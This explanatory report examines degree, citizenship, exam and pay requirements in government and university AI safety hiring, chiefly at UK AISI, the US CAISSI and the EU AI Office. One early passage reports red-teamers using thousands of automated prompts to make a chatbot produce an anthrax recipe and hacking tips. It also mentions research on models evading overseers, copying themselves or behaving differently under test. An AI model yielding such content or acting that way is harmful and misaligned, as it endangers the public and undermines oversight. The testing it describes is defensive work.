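# Credential Requirements in Government and University Hiring for AI Safety

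## How AI safety hiring reached governments and universities

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and making models behave as intended. Until 2023, most of this work took place in non-profits, AI companies and a few university groups, many of which would hire people without the usual degrees if they could show the necessary skill. Governments have since begun hiring too, and universities have taken a larger part. They use hiring rules much older than the field: civil-service ranks, recruitment exams, background checks, citizenship conditions and doctorate requirements.

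### What the researchers do

Much of the work is experimental. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a spring 2026 session in London where four government experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Researchers call this red-teaming because they play the attacker to find a weakness before a real attacker does. The team then reports the weakness to the company, which tries to fix it. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

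Other researchers measure how much a model can do. One test run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI finished it far faster. The institute also studies alignment (how reliably a system behaves as intended), control (how people can oversee a system that may not behave as intended) and autonomy (including whether a system could copy itself or evade its overseers). Some of its staff study whether models recognise tests and behave differently during them, since that would undermine the results of every other test.

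The American counterpart has one team for chemistry and biology and another for cyber attacks. A third group spends part of its time checking whether the tests are statistically sound. The field therefore needs programmers, statisticians, security specialists and biologists, and employers often look for several of these skills in one person. Few degree courses teach the combination. The field also includes policy work, such as drafting rules for AI companies and advising ministers, which requires knowledge of how governments operate.

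### The routes in before 2023

The earliest employers in AI safety were non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, founded in 2000. DeepMind and OpenAI later set up safety teams, followed by Anthropic. People could also work without an employer, because charitable funds gave individuals grants for a few months of independent research. Newcomers taught themselves from reading lists and online courses, or joined a training programme. MATS, which began in 2021, pairs each trainee with an established researcher for several months of mentoring. ARENA, a course of a few weeks in London, teaches the engineering skills needed to build and train language models and examine their inner workings.

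A community-trained researcher is someone who learned AI safety research mainly in these ways rather than through a degree. The term includes graduates, since many people on the fellowships hold a degree, and some a doctorate, but learned safety research outside their university courses.

Few counts exist of how many people took each route before 2023, but later figures are better. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the field's hiring based on material collected in April 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to a count by the same author that was unpublished at the time. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats the 80% as a likely ceiling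 for fellowships as a whole, since MATS is prestigious and may place its people better than most. Many fellows are also quite junior, and the field is short of senior people to supervise them.

These programmes are therefore easy to apply to but very hard to get into. Hiring in the field is also fast. In 2024, Britain's institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service recruitment, for help. The institute explained that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

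### Governments become employers

Britain was the first country to set up an AI safety institute. The New York Times traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the pace of AI progress surprised even them. The government set up a taskforce that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the usual abbreviation, UK AISI, fits both names. It has more than 100 technical staff.

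UK AISI is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its recruits join the civil service and come under its ranks and recruitment principles. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the goodwill of the leading developers. Presumably that goodwill depends partly on whether the developers find its testers worth listening to, so the institute has an unusually direct interest in whom it can hire.

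The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. The institute got its first director in February 2024, and that August it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. It has changed its name twice since. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* pointed out that the new name left out the word "safety".

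The second change followed from a presidential order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Leong (2026) reported at the end of September 2026 in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. The federal government has adopted the new term, though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. CAISI thus became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name on the agency's current web pages. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

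CAISSI is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had lost staff. None of its six teams was hiring when NIST updated the centre's careers page on 30 September.

The European Union's AI Office is a different sort of employer because it is a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened it in June 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, evaluate those models and request access to them. Companies that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In mid-2026 the office had more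 than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to the European Parliament reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission had promised that total for the office's first day, two years earlier, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), and the pace of hiring has been disputed.

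Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, but public posts are still few. The technical fellowships produce several times as many graduates in one year as the British, American and European bodies probably have technical staff in total. The posts offer access to AI models. UK AISI tests leading models before their release, and in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside America that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Researchers who cannot get a government post can do AI safety research elsewhere, but some of these tests have no outside equivalent.

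### Universities

Universities entered the field before governments did. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016. Both were small parts of their universities. The more visible growth since then began among students, who founded AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT in 2022 and at many other universities around that time. The groups run reading courses and help members find fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most of the organisers study computer science or a related subject and hope to become researchers, although Kairos, an organisation that supports such groups, has recently persuaded more of them to consider careers in building up the field.

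University jobs in AI safety are mostly in research groups and departments, while student groups teach people but rarely employ them. Professors normally need a doctorate, but researchers and engineers on grants sometimes do not. Universities and governments also draw on each other's people. UK AISI's research leadership includes former team leaders from Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute is putting more than £15 million into grants for research, much of it by teams outside government.

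### Four kinds of hurdle

People who complain about "credentials" in public hiring, or defend them, often have in mind several different things at once.

An eligibility rule is a condition that applicants must meet before an employer will consider them. The simplest example is citizenship. Every CAISSI employee must be a US citizen, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The head of the British red team that extracted the anthrax recipe is a 25-year-old American, but a Briton of the same ability could not work at CAISSI.

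A selection method is an employer's way of choosing among eligible candidates. *Strategy Lead*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's advert for a policy post at UK AISI, lists the "behaviours" on which the ministry will assess candidates: seeing the big picture, making effective decisions, and communicating and influencing. The ministry uses these to compare candidates and does not bar anyone in advance for lacking them.

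A grade is a rank in a public pay system. It fixes the salary, and often the education or experience that the holder must have. Grades are easily confused with eligibility rules, as an example from outside AI safety shows. In 2026 the Ministry of Justice sought a chief information security officer at SCS 1, the lowest rank of the senior civil service, and restricted the vacancy to people who already worked for the civil service or for certain public bodies. The restriction is an eligibility rule, and the ministry could have dropped it without changing the grade.

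Security vetting is a government check of a person's background before they get access to sensitive information. The resulting permission is called a clearance. Job adverts for the AI Security Institute describe a milder check, in which officials check recruits against a register of civil servants guilty of fraud, whom the government bars from returning for five years. Full vetting also covers areas such as criminal records and personal finances, and in Britain it generally happens only after a candidate receives a conditional offer.

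The distinctions matter because different people control each hurdle. A hiring manager can redesign an interview within weeks, but has little say over a national pay scale and none over the law on citizenship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists citizenship, clearances and law or policy degrees among the factors that shrink the pool of candidates for government work. An agency that wanted a larger pool would have to go to a different authority about each.

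Degrees are the hardest requirement to classify. An employer may refuse to read applications from people without one, which makes the degree an eligibility rule. The pay system may require a degree for a particular grade, so that a person without one can be hired only at a lower rank and salary. Or the people choosing between candidates may count it in someone's favour. The phrase "a degree or equivalent experience" in an advert could mean any of these, and a community-trained researcher would fare differently under each.

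### Credentials and tests

A credential, such as a doctorate in computer science, proves past study. A university examined the holder once, perhaps fifteen years ago, and any employer can now easily check that the degree was awarded. A test, such as UK AISI's technical interviews, gives some evidence of what a candidate can do now, but it takes more work. The employer has to write the questions, find people able to judge the answers and repeat the exercise for each candidate.

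A recruitment exam in general reasoning and an exercise in red-teaming a language model both test present skill, but they test different skills, so an employer can rely on tests and still test for the wrong thing. Credentials can also come from outside universities. The AI safety community grew up without formal qualifications but has produced some informal ones, such as fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that taking part in a fellowship helps people prove their commitment to prospective employers. A place on a programme that rejects 97 of every 100 applicants can work much as a degree does, by showing employers that someone else has already screened the candidate.

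Governments and universities combine credentials and tests when hiring, and the balance varies between employers and sometimes between posts at the same employer. They are hiring more of the people who do AI safety research. Do their formal requirements make the field more competent and accountable, do they shut out people it needs, or does the result depend on how each employer designs its rules?

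## Three views of formal requirements

### Requirements as a safeguard

A long-standing argument for formal hiring rules is that they stop people in power from giving public jobs to friends and allies. Britain has had a regulator for this purpose, the Civil Service Commission, since the nineteenth century, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment*. A 2010 Act requires departments to choose staff "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition", and the Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* defines these terms. "Merit" means the job must go to the person who would do it best, measured against criteria the department has published. "Fair" means the panel must assess every candidate without bias and in the same way. "Open" means the department must advertise the post and let anyone apply.

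Many of the rules limit what insiders may do. Panel members must declare any applicant they already know. They rank the candidates they think could do the job, and the department must offer it to the top-ranked candidate. A minister may meet shortlisted candidates with someone from the Commission present, but may not add or remove names. An applicant's affiliations, or the jobs of their friends and relatives, must not count for or against them. The chair records the evidence behind the ranking, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain.

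Such records can also help a body that tests or regulates AI companies defend its staff's competence. A developer facing a fine from the EU's AI Office has a motive to question whether the officials responsible are qualified, and the office is in a stronger position if it can show how it chose them.

Hiring in the AI safety community often works differently. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford's critique in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team. Altair found it "just so much easier" to take on someone familiar than to check a stranger from the internet. Ford accepts that this is efficient but thinks it has drawbacks. Many of the field's funders and researchers live and work in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and one funder, Coefficient Giving, has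 put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) Ford argues that people in such a small circle can mistake agreement for truth. Peer review, credentials and years of training slow other sciences down, but they also earn scientists public trust, which AI safety researchers gave up when they avoided those delays.

Some evidence supports the description. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* collected eight accounts from senior staff at AI safety organisations, seven in interviews and one in writing. In these accounts, personal connections were the most reliable way into jobs in operations and management, and managers who had spent their careers inside the field had trouble judging experience gained in government or consulting. The sample is tiny and includes few technical organisations, but the findings fit with *New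 talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, in which 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as their most complicated career change. Informal hiring evidently excludes people too, including some with excellent conventional credentials.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a larger dataset, mapping co-authorship on 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as bias. 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields. This is good evidence of insularity but weaker evidence that formal requirements would reduce it, because the papers came from established academic conferences and the ethics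 researchers also worked mostly with each other.

Several readers who replied to Transformer thought the critique was out of date. One pointed out that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now advertises on LinkedIn to reach people outside the community. Another noted that most participants in the MATS fellowship publish at mainstream conferences.

These issues caused a public dispute in the United States in early 2024. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited anonymous sources who said NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had led a safety team at OpenAI and had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the field. The staff reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity. The sources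 also alleged that the Commerce Secretary had chosen him directly and that officials had rushed the appointment. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" and that the government should celebrate quick hiring. The US Department of Commerce went ahead, and its *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety.

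Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, so a degree requirement would have made no difference. The staff objected to his affiliations and to how the department chose him. An advertised competition with a written ranking might have addressed the complaint about the process, and perhaps softened the one about his affiliations. The argument for formal requirements is strongest here, but it is mostly an argument for open procedure. The British principles do not require a degree, and each department writes its own criteria, which can leave out qualifications.

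### Requirements as a barrier

The argument against formal requirements starts with how young the field is. Modern work on alignment grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has no degree. Later researchers without doctorates have reached senior posts in companies. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a forum post by someone who left a doctoral programme in Germany, points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study the inner workings of AI models, hold no graduate degrees. The post calls the field "very non-credentialist" and says that employers want to see good work, which a doctorate is only one way to produce.

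When Ian Hogarth arrived at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in June 2023 to chair the government's AI taskforce, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who specialised in the most advanced AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join that April, as Hogarth recounts in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023). A rule requiring a finished doctorate would have excluded Rajkumar and left the department without a specialist in the most advanced AI.

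In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they wanted people who cared about the risks of AI and had a strong record, whether from years of work or "a few impressive projects". The article recommends BlueDot's own free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, so even employers with little interest in degrees seem to welcome some kind of certificate. *AI safety technical research career review*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says strong software engineers could apply for some research jobs immediately, without a background in machine learning. It recommends a doctorate as another route for people who could get into one of the top ten programmes.

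A doctorate requirement also delays entry to a fast-moving field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in this field is like three years elsewhere. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that the speed of the technology relative to government keeps her awake at night. A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country. Someone who began a five-year programme in summer 2023, when Britain's taskforce was first hiring, would finish in 2028. Anyone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come before then will think a doctorate requirement keeps people out until those decisions have been made.

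Adam Gleave, founder of the research non-profit FAR.AI, defends the doctorate in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, specifically as preparation for becoming a research lead, who decides which ideas deserve a team's time. Gleave argues that testing an idea can take six months, so a person working alone learns only twice a year whether their judgement was good, whereas a good supervisor can react to a new idea every week. The student gradually learns to predict the supervisor's reactions and eventually to disagree, which Gleave estimates takes about five years. Independent researchers usually lack such a mentor, and engineers in companies mostly carry out other people's ideas.

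Gleave also lists checks that people without a doctorate or close supervision often omit, such as comparing a new method with a simple existing one, or repeating an experiment with different random starting points to see whether the result holds. A government body that publishes test results about named companies would presumably want its staff to make these basic checks. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) takes a milder line, urging people who have finished MATS or ARENA to apply because applying takes little effort and they can leave the PhD if something better turns up.

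The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Gleave says that a doctorate is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety, and recommends that people who want to be excellent research engineers join a good team instead. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* concedes that professors need a doctorate and that people working on AI governance gain credibility from one. Those exceptions cover many of the university and government jobs discussed here. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether technical staff below the level of research lead should need the degree, and whether research leads can learn the job another way.

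In response to Gleave, one reader objected that many programmes teach bad methods and reward obscure writing, and that some encourage fraud. Gleave replied that most people with flawed supervisors still became fine researchers, though perhaps largely because of how programmes select applicants. If universities admit people who would have done well anyway, employers could find that doctorate holders are better researchers even though the doctorate taught them little.

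### How a degree can sort people without teaching them

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence modeled how this can happen. In his model, an employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. Applicants can study before they apply, but studying does not make them worth more. Each unit of study costs the less productive applicants 1 in money, time and effort, and the more productive applicants 0.5.

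Suppose a degree takes 1.5 units of study, and the employer believes that applicants with a degree are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and sets wages to match. Studying for less than a degree doesn't raise the wage, and neither does studying beyond one, so each applicant either takes the degree or does not study at all. The table gives the wage minus the cost of study.

| Applicant | Without the degree | With the degree |
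|---|---|---|
| Less productive (worth 1) | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| More productive (worth 2) | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Only the more productive applicants are better off with the degree. The employer hires some graduates and some non-graduates, and finds that every graduate is worth 2 and every non-graduate is worth 1. This confirms the employer's belief, so the employer keeps the rule. The degree sorts people perfectly without making anyone better at the job.

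The threshold of 1.5 is arbitrary. For a threshold of t units, less productive applicants will not study if 1 is greater than 2 − t, so t must be above 1. More productive applicants will study if 2 − t/2 is greater than 1, so t must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 is therefore self-sustaining. With a threshold of 1.1, a productive applicant is left with 1.45 after the cost of study. With a threshold of 1.9, the same applicant is left with only 1.05, and the employer learns nothing more.

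Both groups can lose from the arrangement. If the groups are the same size and the employer ignores degrees, it pays everyone the average, 1.5. Under the degree rule in the table, the less productive get 1 and the more productive are left with 1.25. Productive applicants gain from that rule only if they make up less than a quarter of the pool. Autor (2016) explains to students in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that the information a degree conveys may be worth less to society than it costs. Spence adds that getting the right people into the right jobs has its own value, so the fair comparison is between degrees and other realistic ways of sorting applicants. For an AI safety employer, the obvious alternative is a test of the relevant skills.

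A requirement can also persist when it does not separate more productive applicants from less productive ones. Suppose again that the groups are equal in size, and that the employer assumes anyone without a certain certificate is worth 1. If the certificate takes less than 0.5 units of study, even the less productive will get it, because the average wage of 1.5 minus the cost of study is still more than 1. Everyone then holds the certificate, so the employer cannot use it to distinguish the groups. Spence writes that such prerequisites "serve no function", but each applicant is still better off with the certificate than without it.

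Spence also notes that an employer whose beliefs drive a group of people away gets no evidence about how they would have performed, so a mistaken belief can last indefinitely. In public hiring, eligibility rules carry more of this risk than selection methods do. A panel that merely gives some weight to a doctorate will occasionally appoint someone without one and see how they do, which can't happen if the agency refuses to read applications from people without doctorates.

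Spence assumed that study taught nothing in order to isolate the sorting effect, so the model does not prove that doctorates are useless. He said that the argument could allow for some useful learning. The model also depends on study being less burdensome for productive people, which Spence thought might be true for some jobs and not for others. It may not be true in AI safety. An engineer who could earn a very large salary at an AI company gives up far more by spending five years on a doctorate than a weaker candidate does. If that extra loss outweighs the advantage of finding study easier, a doctorate requirement will put off some of the people the employer most wants.

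### Design as the deciding factor

A third view is that arguments about degrees miss the obstacles that matter most. Its proponents' main example is UK AISI. The government modelled the original taskforce on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, giving it £100 million and "the same agility and delegated authority", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth described it as "a start-up inside government" that was hiring "at start-up speed". Within 11 weeks its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience with the most advanced AI. By May 2024 there were over 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), in which Hogarth mentions "difficulties and bureaucracy" along the way but does not describe them.

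The Frontier AI Taskforce did this within the civil service. It told the public that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", including the usual Treasury controls, checks on conflicts of interest and limits on the jobs people could take afterwards. Those rules are more flexible than their reputation suggests. The Civil Service Commission regards itself as "a guardian of principles and not of processes". It states in its principles that no single process is right for every post, and it does not require an interview. Departments can also make some temporary appointments without a full competition if the need is urgent or the skills are highly specialised.

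On this view, a well-designed skills test could satisfy both of the other camps. If a department advertises the test to everyone and marks it against published criteria, it meets the demand for open competition. It also gives community-trained researchers a chance to show what they can do.

Hogarth's reports treat pay as a far larger problem than qualifications. The hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join. Computer Weekly quoted its second progress report: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." By 2026, according to The New York Times, the institute paid staff below its most senior level up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff had turned down packages worth millions.

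Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, attributes the office's difficulties to low pay, slow hiring and the requirement of EU citizenship. UK AISI, by contrast, could hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and at least two of the EU office's staff moved there that year. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales left the EU office little room to compete with companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, described candidates who took other jobs while they waited for an answer. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface thought that the pool of European experts was very small in any case. None of the three named degree requirements as the main difficulty.

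In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel worried that the Commission would fill the post of lead scientific adviser from among its own officials. They mentioned suspicions that its internal rules might prevent it from looking elsewhere. Restricting the post to existing staff can exclude outsiders whatever their credentials, whether they are distinguished professors or self-taught programmers.

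The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of design. UK AISI began with more than twice the AI Office's budget and has no law to enforce. Hogarth was also reporting on the institute as its chair. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) gives the institute's "core KPI", or main performance measure, as the team's total years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. That measure ignores degrees, but it is still a kind of credential. People gain such experience largely at a few companies, including those whose models the institute tests, and someone straight out of a fellowship adds almost nothing to the total. *A shrinking path to safety* (Edinburgh Futures Institute, 2023) raised a related doubt about whether technical expertise alone would be enough for the government to keep AI safe.

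Flexible hiring rules can reduce the conflict between speed and fairness but not remove it. When a department uses an exemption to skip open competition and hire a specialist quickly, it gives up the safeguard that defenders of formal rules value most. British departments must be able to justify each exception and report on their use of them, which limits the damage, but other potential candidates still have no chance to apply.

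### Five questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay a fair competition is worth. Much of it turns on facts:

1. What do the rules demand? If most government and university posts in AI safety are open to people without a doctorate, or without any degree, then the complaint about exclusion has to rest on pay, nationality, vetting or delay.
2. Do degrees, exams and skills tests pick people who do the job better? Gleave's defence of the doctorate and Spence's model both allow that they might, but for different reasons.
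3. Whom have these employers hired, and whom would their rules turn away? A strict rule does little harm if nearly all the strong candidates meet it anyway, and a lenient one does little good if panels still prefer people with doctorates.
4. Can placement fellowships, which pay for or arrange a fixed period of work in a government office, get capable people past the rules? They may instead select the same people that the ordinary route would have admitted.
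5. Is AI safety becoming a profession, with a body of knowledge that its members agree on and some control over who may practise? Until it has such a body of knowledge, nobody can design a qualification that reliably certifies it.

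## The European Union's AI Office: exams, contract agents and diplomas

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it hires under staff rules that date from 1962 and apply to the Commission's clerks as well as its AI safety specialists. These rules require a university degree or equivalent training for the office's technical jobs, although the latest job advert for technologists does not mention either.

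### Officials, temporary agents and contract agents

The Commission employs three main kinds of staff, as the European Court of Auditors explains in *The European Personnel Selection Office* (2020). Officials hold permanent posts, often for their whole careers. Candidates for these posts must pass an open competition run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which serves all the EU institutions.

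Temporary agents do the same kinds of work on the same grades, usually for a limited period, and an institution can recruit them itself. In summer 2026, for example, the European Commission (2026) advertised for a temporary agent at grades AD 5 to AD 7 to join a team reviewing its organisation.

Contract agents work under the supervision of officials or temporary agents and do not fill a post in the permanent staff plan. They belong to one of four function groups, from manual work in group I to administrative, advisory and technical work in group IV. The AI Office's technology specialists are contract agents in group IV.

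| | Officials (administrators) | Temporary agents (administrators) | Contract agents (group IV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | EPSO competition | Often the institution's own procedure | Database search, tests and interview |
| Length of employment | Permanent | Usually up to six years | Up to six years at the AI Office |
| Usual minimum education | Three-year degree | Three-year degree | Three-year degree or, by exception, equivalent professional training |

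### The exam for permanent posts

In February 2026, EPSO opened a competition for 1,490 places at AD 5, the entry grade for administrators (EPSO, 2026). It was the first such exam in seven years. The EU had simplified it and moved it online after technical problems and legal disputes, according to *EPSO exam* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026). Candidates had to be EU citizens with a diploma in any subject from at least three years of university study. They needed no work experience.

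| Test | Questions | Minutes | Pass mark | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 20 | 35 | 10 out of 20 | 35% |
| Numerical reasoning | 10 | 20 | 10 out of 20, combined with abstract | None |
| Abstract reasoning | 10 | 10 | 10 out of 20, combined with numerical | None |
| Knowledge of the EU | 30 | 40 | 15 out of 30 | 25% |
| Digital skills | 40 | 30 | 20 out of 40 | 25% |
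| Essay on EU matters | – | 40 | 5 out of 10 | 15% |

EPSO uses the numerical and abstract reasoning tests only to eliminate candidates, not to rank them, so a perfect numerical score gives a gifted mathematician no advantage over others who pass. The digital skills test covers skills such as handling information, communicating online and creating digital content. No part of the exam tests whether a candidate could find a dangerous capability in a language model. This is reasonable for an exam that recruits general administrators for every EU institution, but it makes the exam a poor way to find AI safety researchers.

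EPSO checks diplomas near the end of the exam. It ranks the people who pass the multiple-choice tests, then marks the essays and examines the diplomas of only the top 2,235 or so, which is one and a half times the number of places. Someone without a degree could get through most of the exam before this check, but every applicant must declare that they meet the conditions, and EPSO can disqualify people for false declarations.

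Batista Cabanas and Heinz reported that EPSO expected more than 50,000 candidates, of whom about 3% would succeed. EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) gives the final number of applicants as 174,727, 45% of them from Italy. That makes 117 applicants for each place, a success rate below 1%. The rate among people who take the tests will be slightly higher, since some applicants always drop out beforehand. Successful candidates join a reserve list, from which the institutions may or may not hire them.

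The number of applicants also slowed the exam. Under EPSO's *Notice amending the notice of open competition* (2026), issued on 30 June, candidates take the reasoning tests first, and only those who pass go on to the rest of the exam. EPSO (2026) expected these tests to begin in October or November, about seven months after applications closed. Few researchers who are used to starting work a week after applying would wait that long.

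EPSO also holds competitions for specialists. In May 2026 it opened one at grade AD 7 in four areas of information technology, including data science (EPSO, 2026). According to the European Court of Auditors, AD 7 competitions usually require four years of university and at least six years of experience. They suit established professionals better than people who have just finished a fellowship.

### How the AI Office finds contract agents

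The contract-agent route is more relevant to AI safety researchers. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applications from July of that year, estimates that the office will have about 40 contract posts to fill during 2027, if the EU budget allows. The total covers lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists, so the number of technical posts will be smaller. Candidates go through five steps:

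1. The candidate registers in EPSO's database for contract agents, known as CAST, under a profile in the right function group. Registration is open all year.
2. The candidate also fills in a form expressing interest in the AI Office. The deadline in 2026 was 8 September.
3. Whenever a post falls vacant, Commission staff search these forms for the "best matches".
4. The Commission may invite the best matches to take the CAST tests, which are multiple-choice tests on a computer, or to attend an interview, or both. A candidate can apply without having taken the tests but must pass them before starting work.
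5. A successful candidate gets a contract for one year, which the Commission can extend to a total of six.

This order suits specialists better than the AD 5 exam does, because the Commission looks at particular skills first and tests only the candidates it is already interested in.

The process is also less transparent, because the call includes no marking scheme for the best matches. Passing the tests does not entitle anyone to a job, so a manager could choose a self-taught researcher with excellent published work or just someone they already know of. An unsuccessful applicant would struggle to tell which had happened. Defenders of formal requirements would prefer the AD 5 exam, which has published weightings and a strict ranking.

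Both routes require a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. For the AD 5 exam, EPSO defines these as at least C1 (advanced) and B2 (upper intermediate) on the common European scale, in reading, writing, listening and speaking. Candidates take the reasoning tests in their stronger language and the rest of the exam in the other. English is an official EU language, so a German or Polish researcher with good English will usually meet the requirement, but an Irish researcher who speaks only English will not.

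### The degree disappears from the advert

The AI Office asked for far more formal education when it first recruited technologists. In early 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the AI Act run by the Future of Life Institute, listed the requirements: a master's degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant subject, and at least one year of technical work experience. Experience of testing AI models, including alignment and red-teaming, was an advantage but not a requirement, and it could not substitute for the master's degree.

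The 2026 call puts the skills first. It describes ten kinds of technology specialist:

- machine learning
- software engineering
- research on AI's effects on society
- security
- safety
- project management
- auditing
- particular areas of risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control
- computing infrastructure
- forecasting

The safety specialists' skills include model evaluation, red-teaming, interpretability and alignment, much the same subjects that fellowships such as MATS teach. Strong software engineers with a "demonstrable interest" in AI need not have worked on it. Candidates may match one or more descriptions, or offer a different mix of skills.

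The call names no degree for any of the ten, but it does for other jobs. Legal officers need a master's degree in law with two years' experience, or a bachelor's with three, and paralegals need a post-secondary diploma and two years' experience. Since the Commission specified qualifications for these jobs, it probably left a degree out of the technologists' description on purpose.

### What Article 82 still requires

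Contract agents are governed by the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, part of the European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC), laying down the Staff Regulations* (2026), which a job advert cannot override. Article 82 of the Conditions sets a minimum level of education for each function group. For group IV, the minimum is a diploma from at least three years of completed university study or, "where justified in the interest of the service", professional training of an equivalent level.

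The Commission chose to require a master's degree in the 2024 call, although a bachelor's degree would have met the legal minimum. It could drop the master's requirement without anyone's permission, but it cannot drop the legal minimum, so a technologist applying under the 2026 advert still has to meet it.

For group IV, Article 82 allows equivalent training to replace the diploma but does not mention experience. For groups II and III, it accepts "professional training or professional experience of an equivalent level". On a plain reading, a programmer who left school at 18 and spent ten years building AI systems would not qualify for group IV without equivalent training.

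Community-trained researchers are in a slightly better position because they have attended courses. Article 82 does not define "equivalent", but it would be hard to argue that a single short programme such as ARENA or MATS is equivalent to three years at university. Someone who had completed several programmes might have a better case. The Commission would also have to justify the exception, and the advert does not indicate whether it would be willing to, so the exception is too uncertain for someone without a degree to plan a career around.

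The Commission may waive documentary proof of education for a first contract of up to three months, but the recruit must still have the required education. The AI Office's contracts start at one year, so this exception does not cover them.

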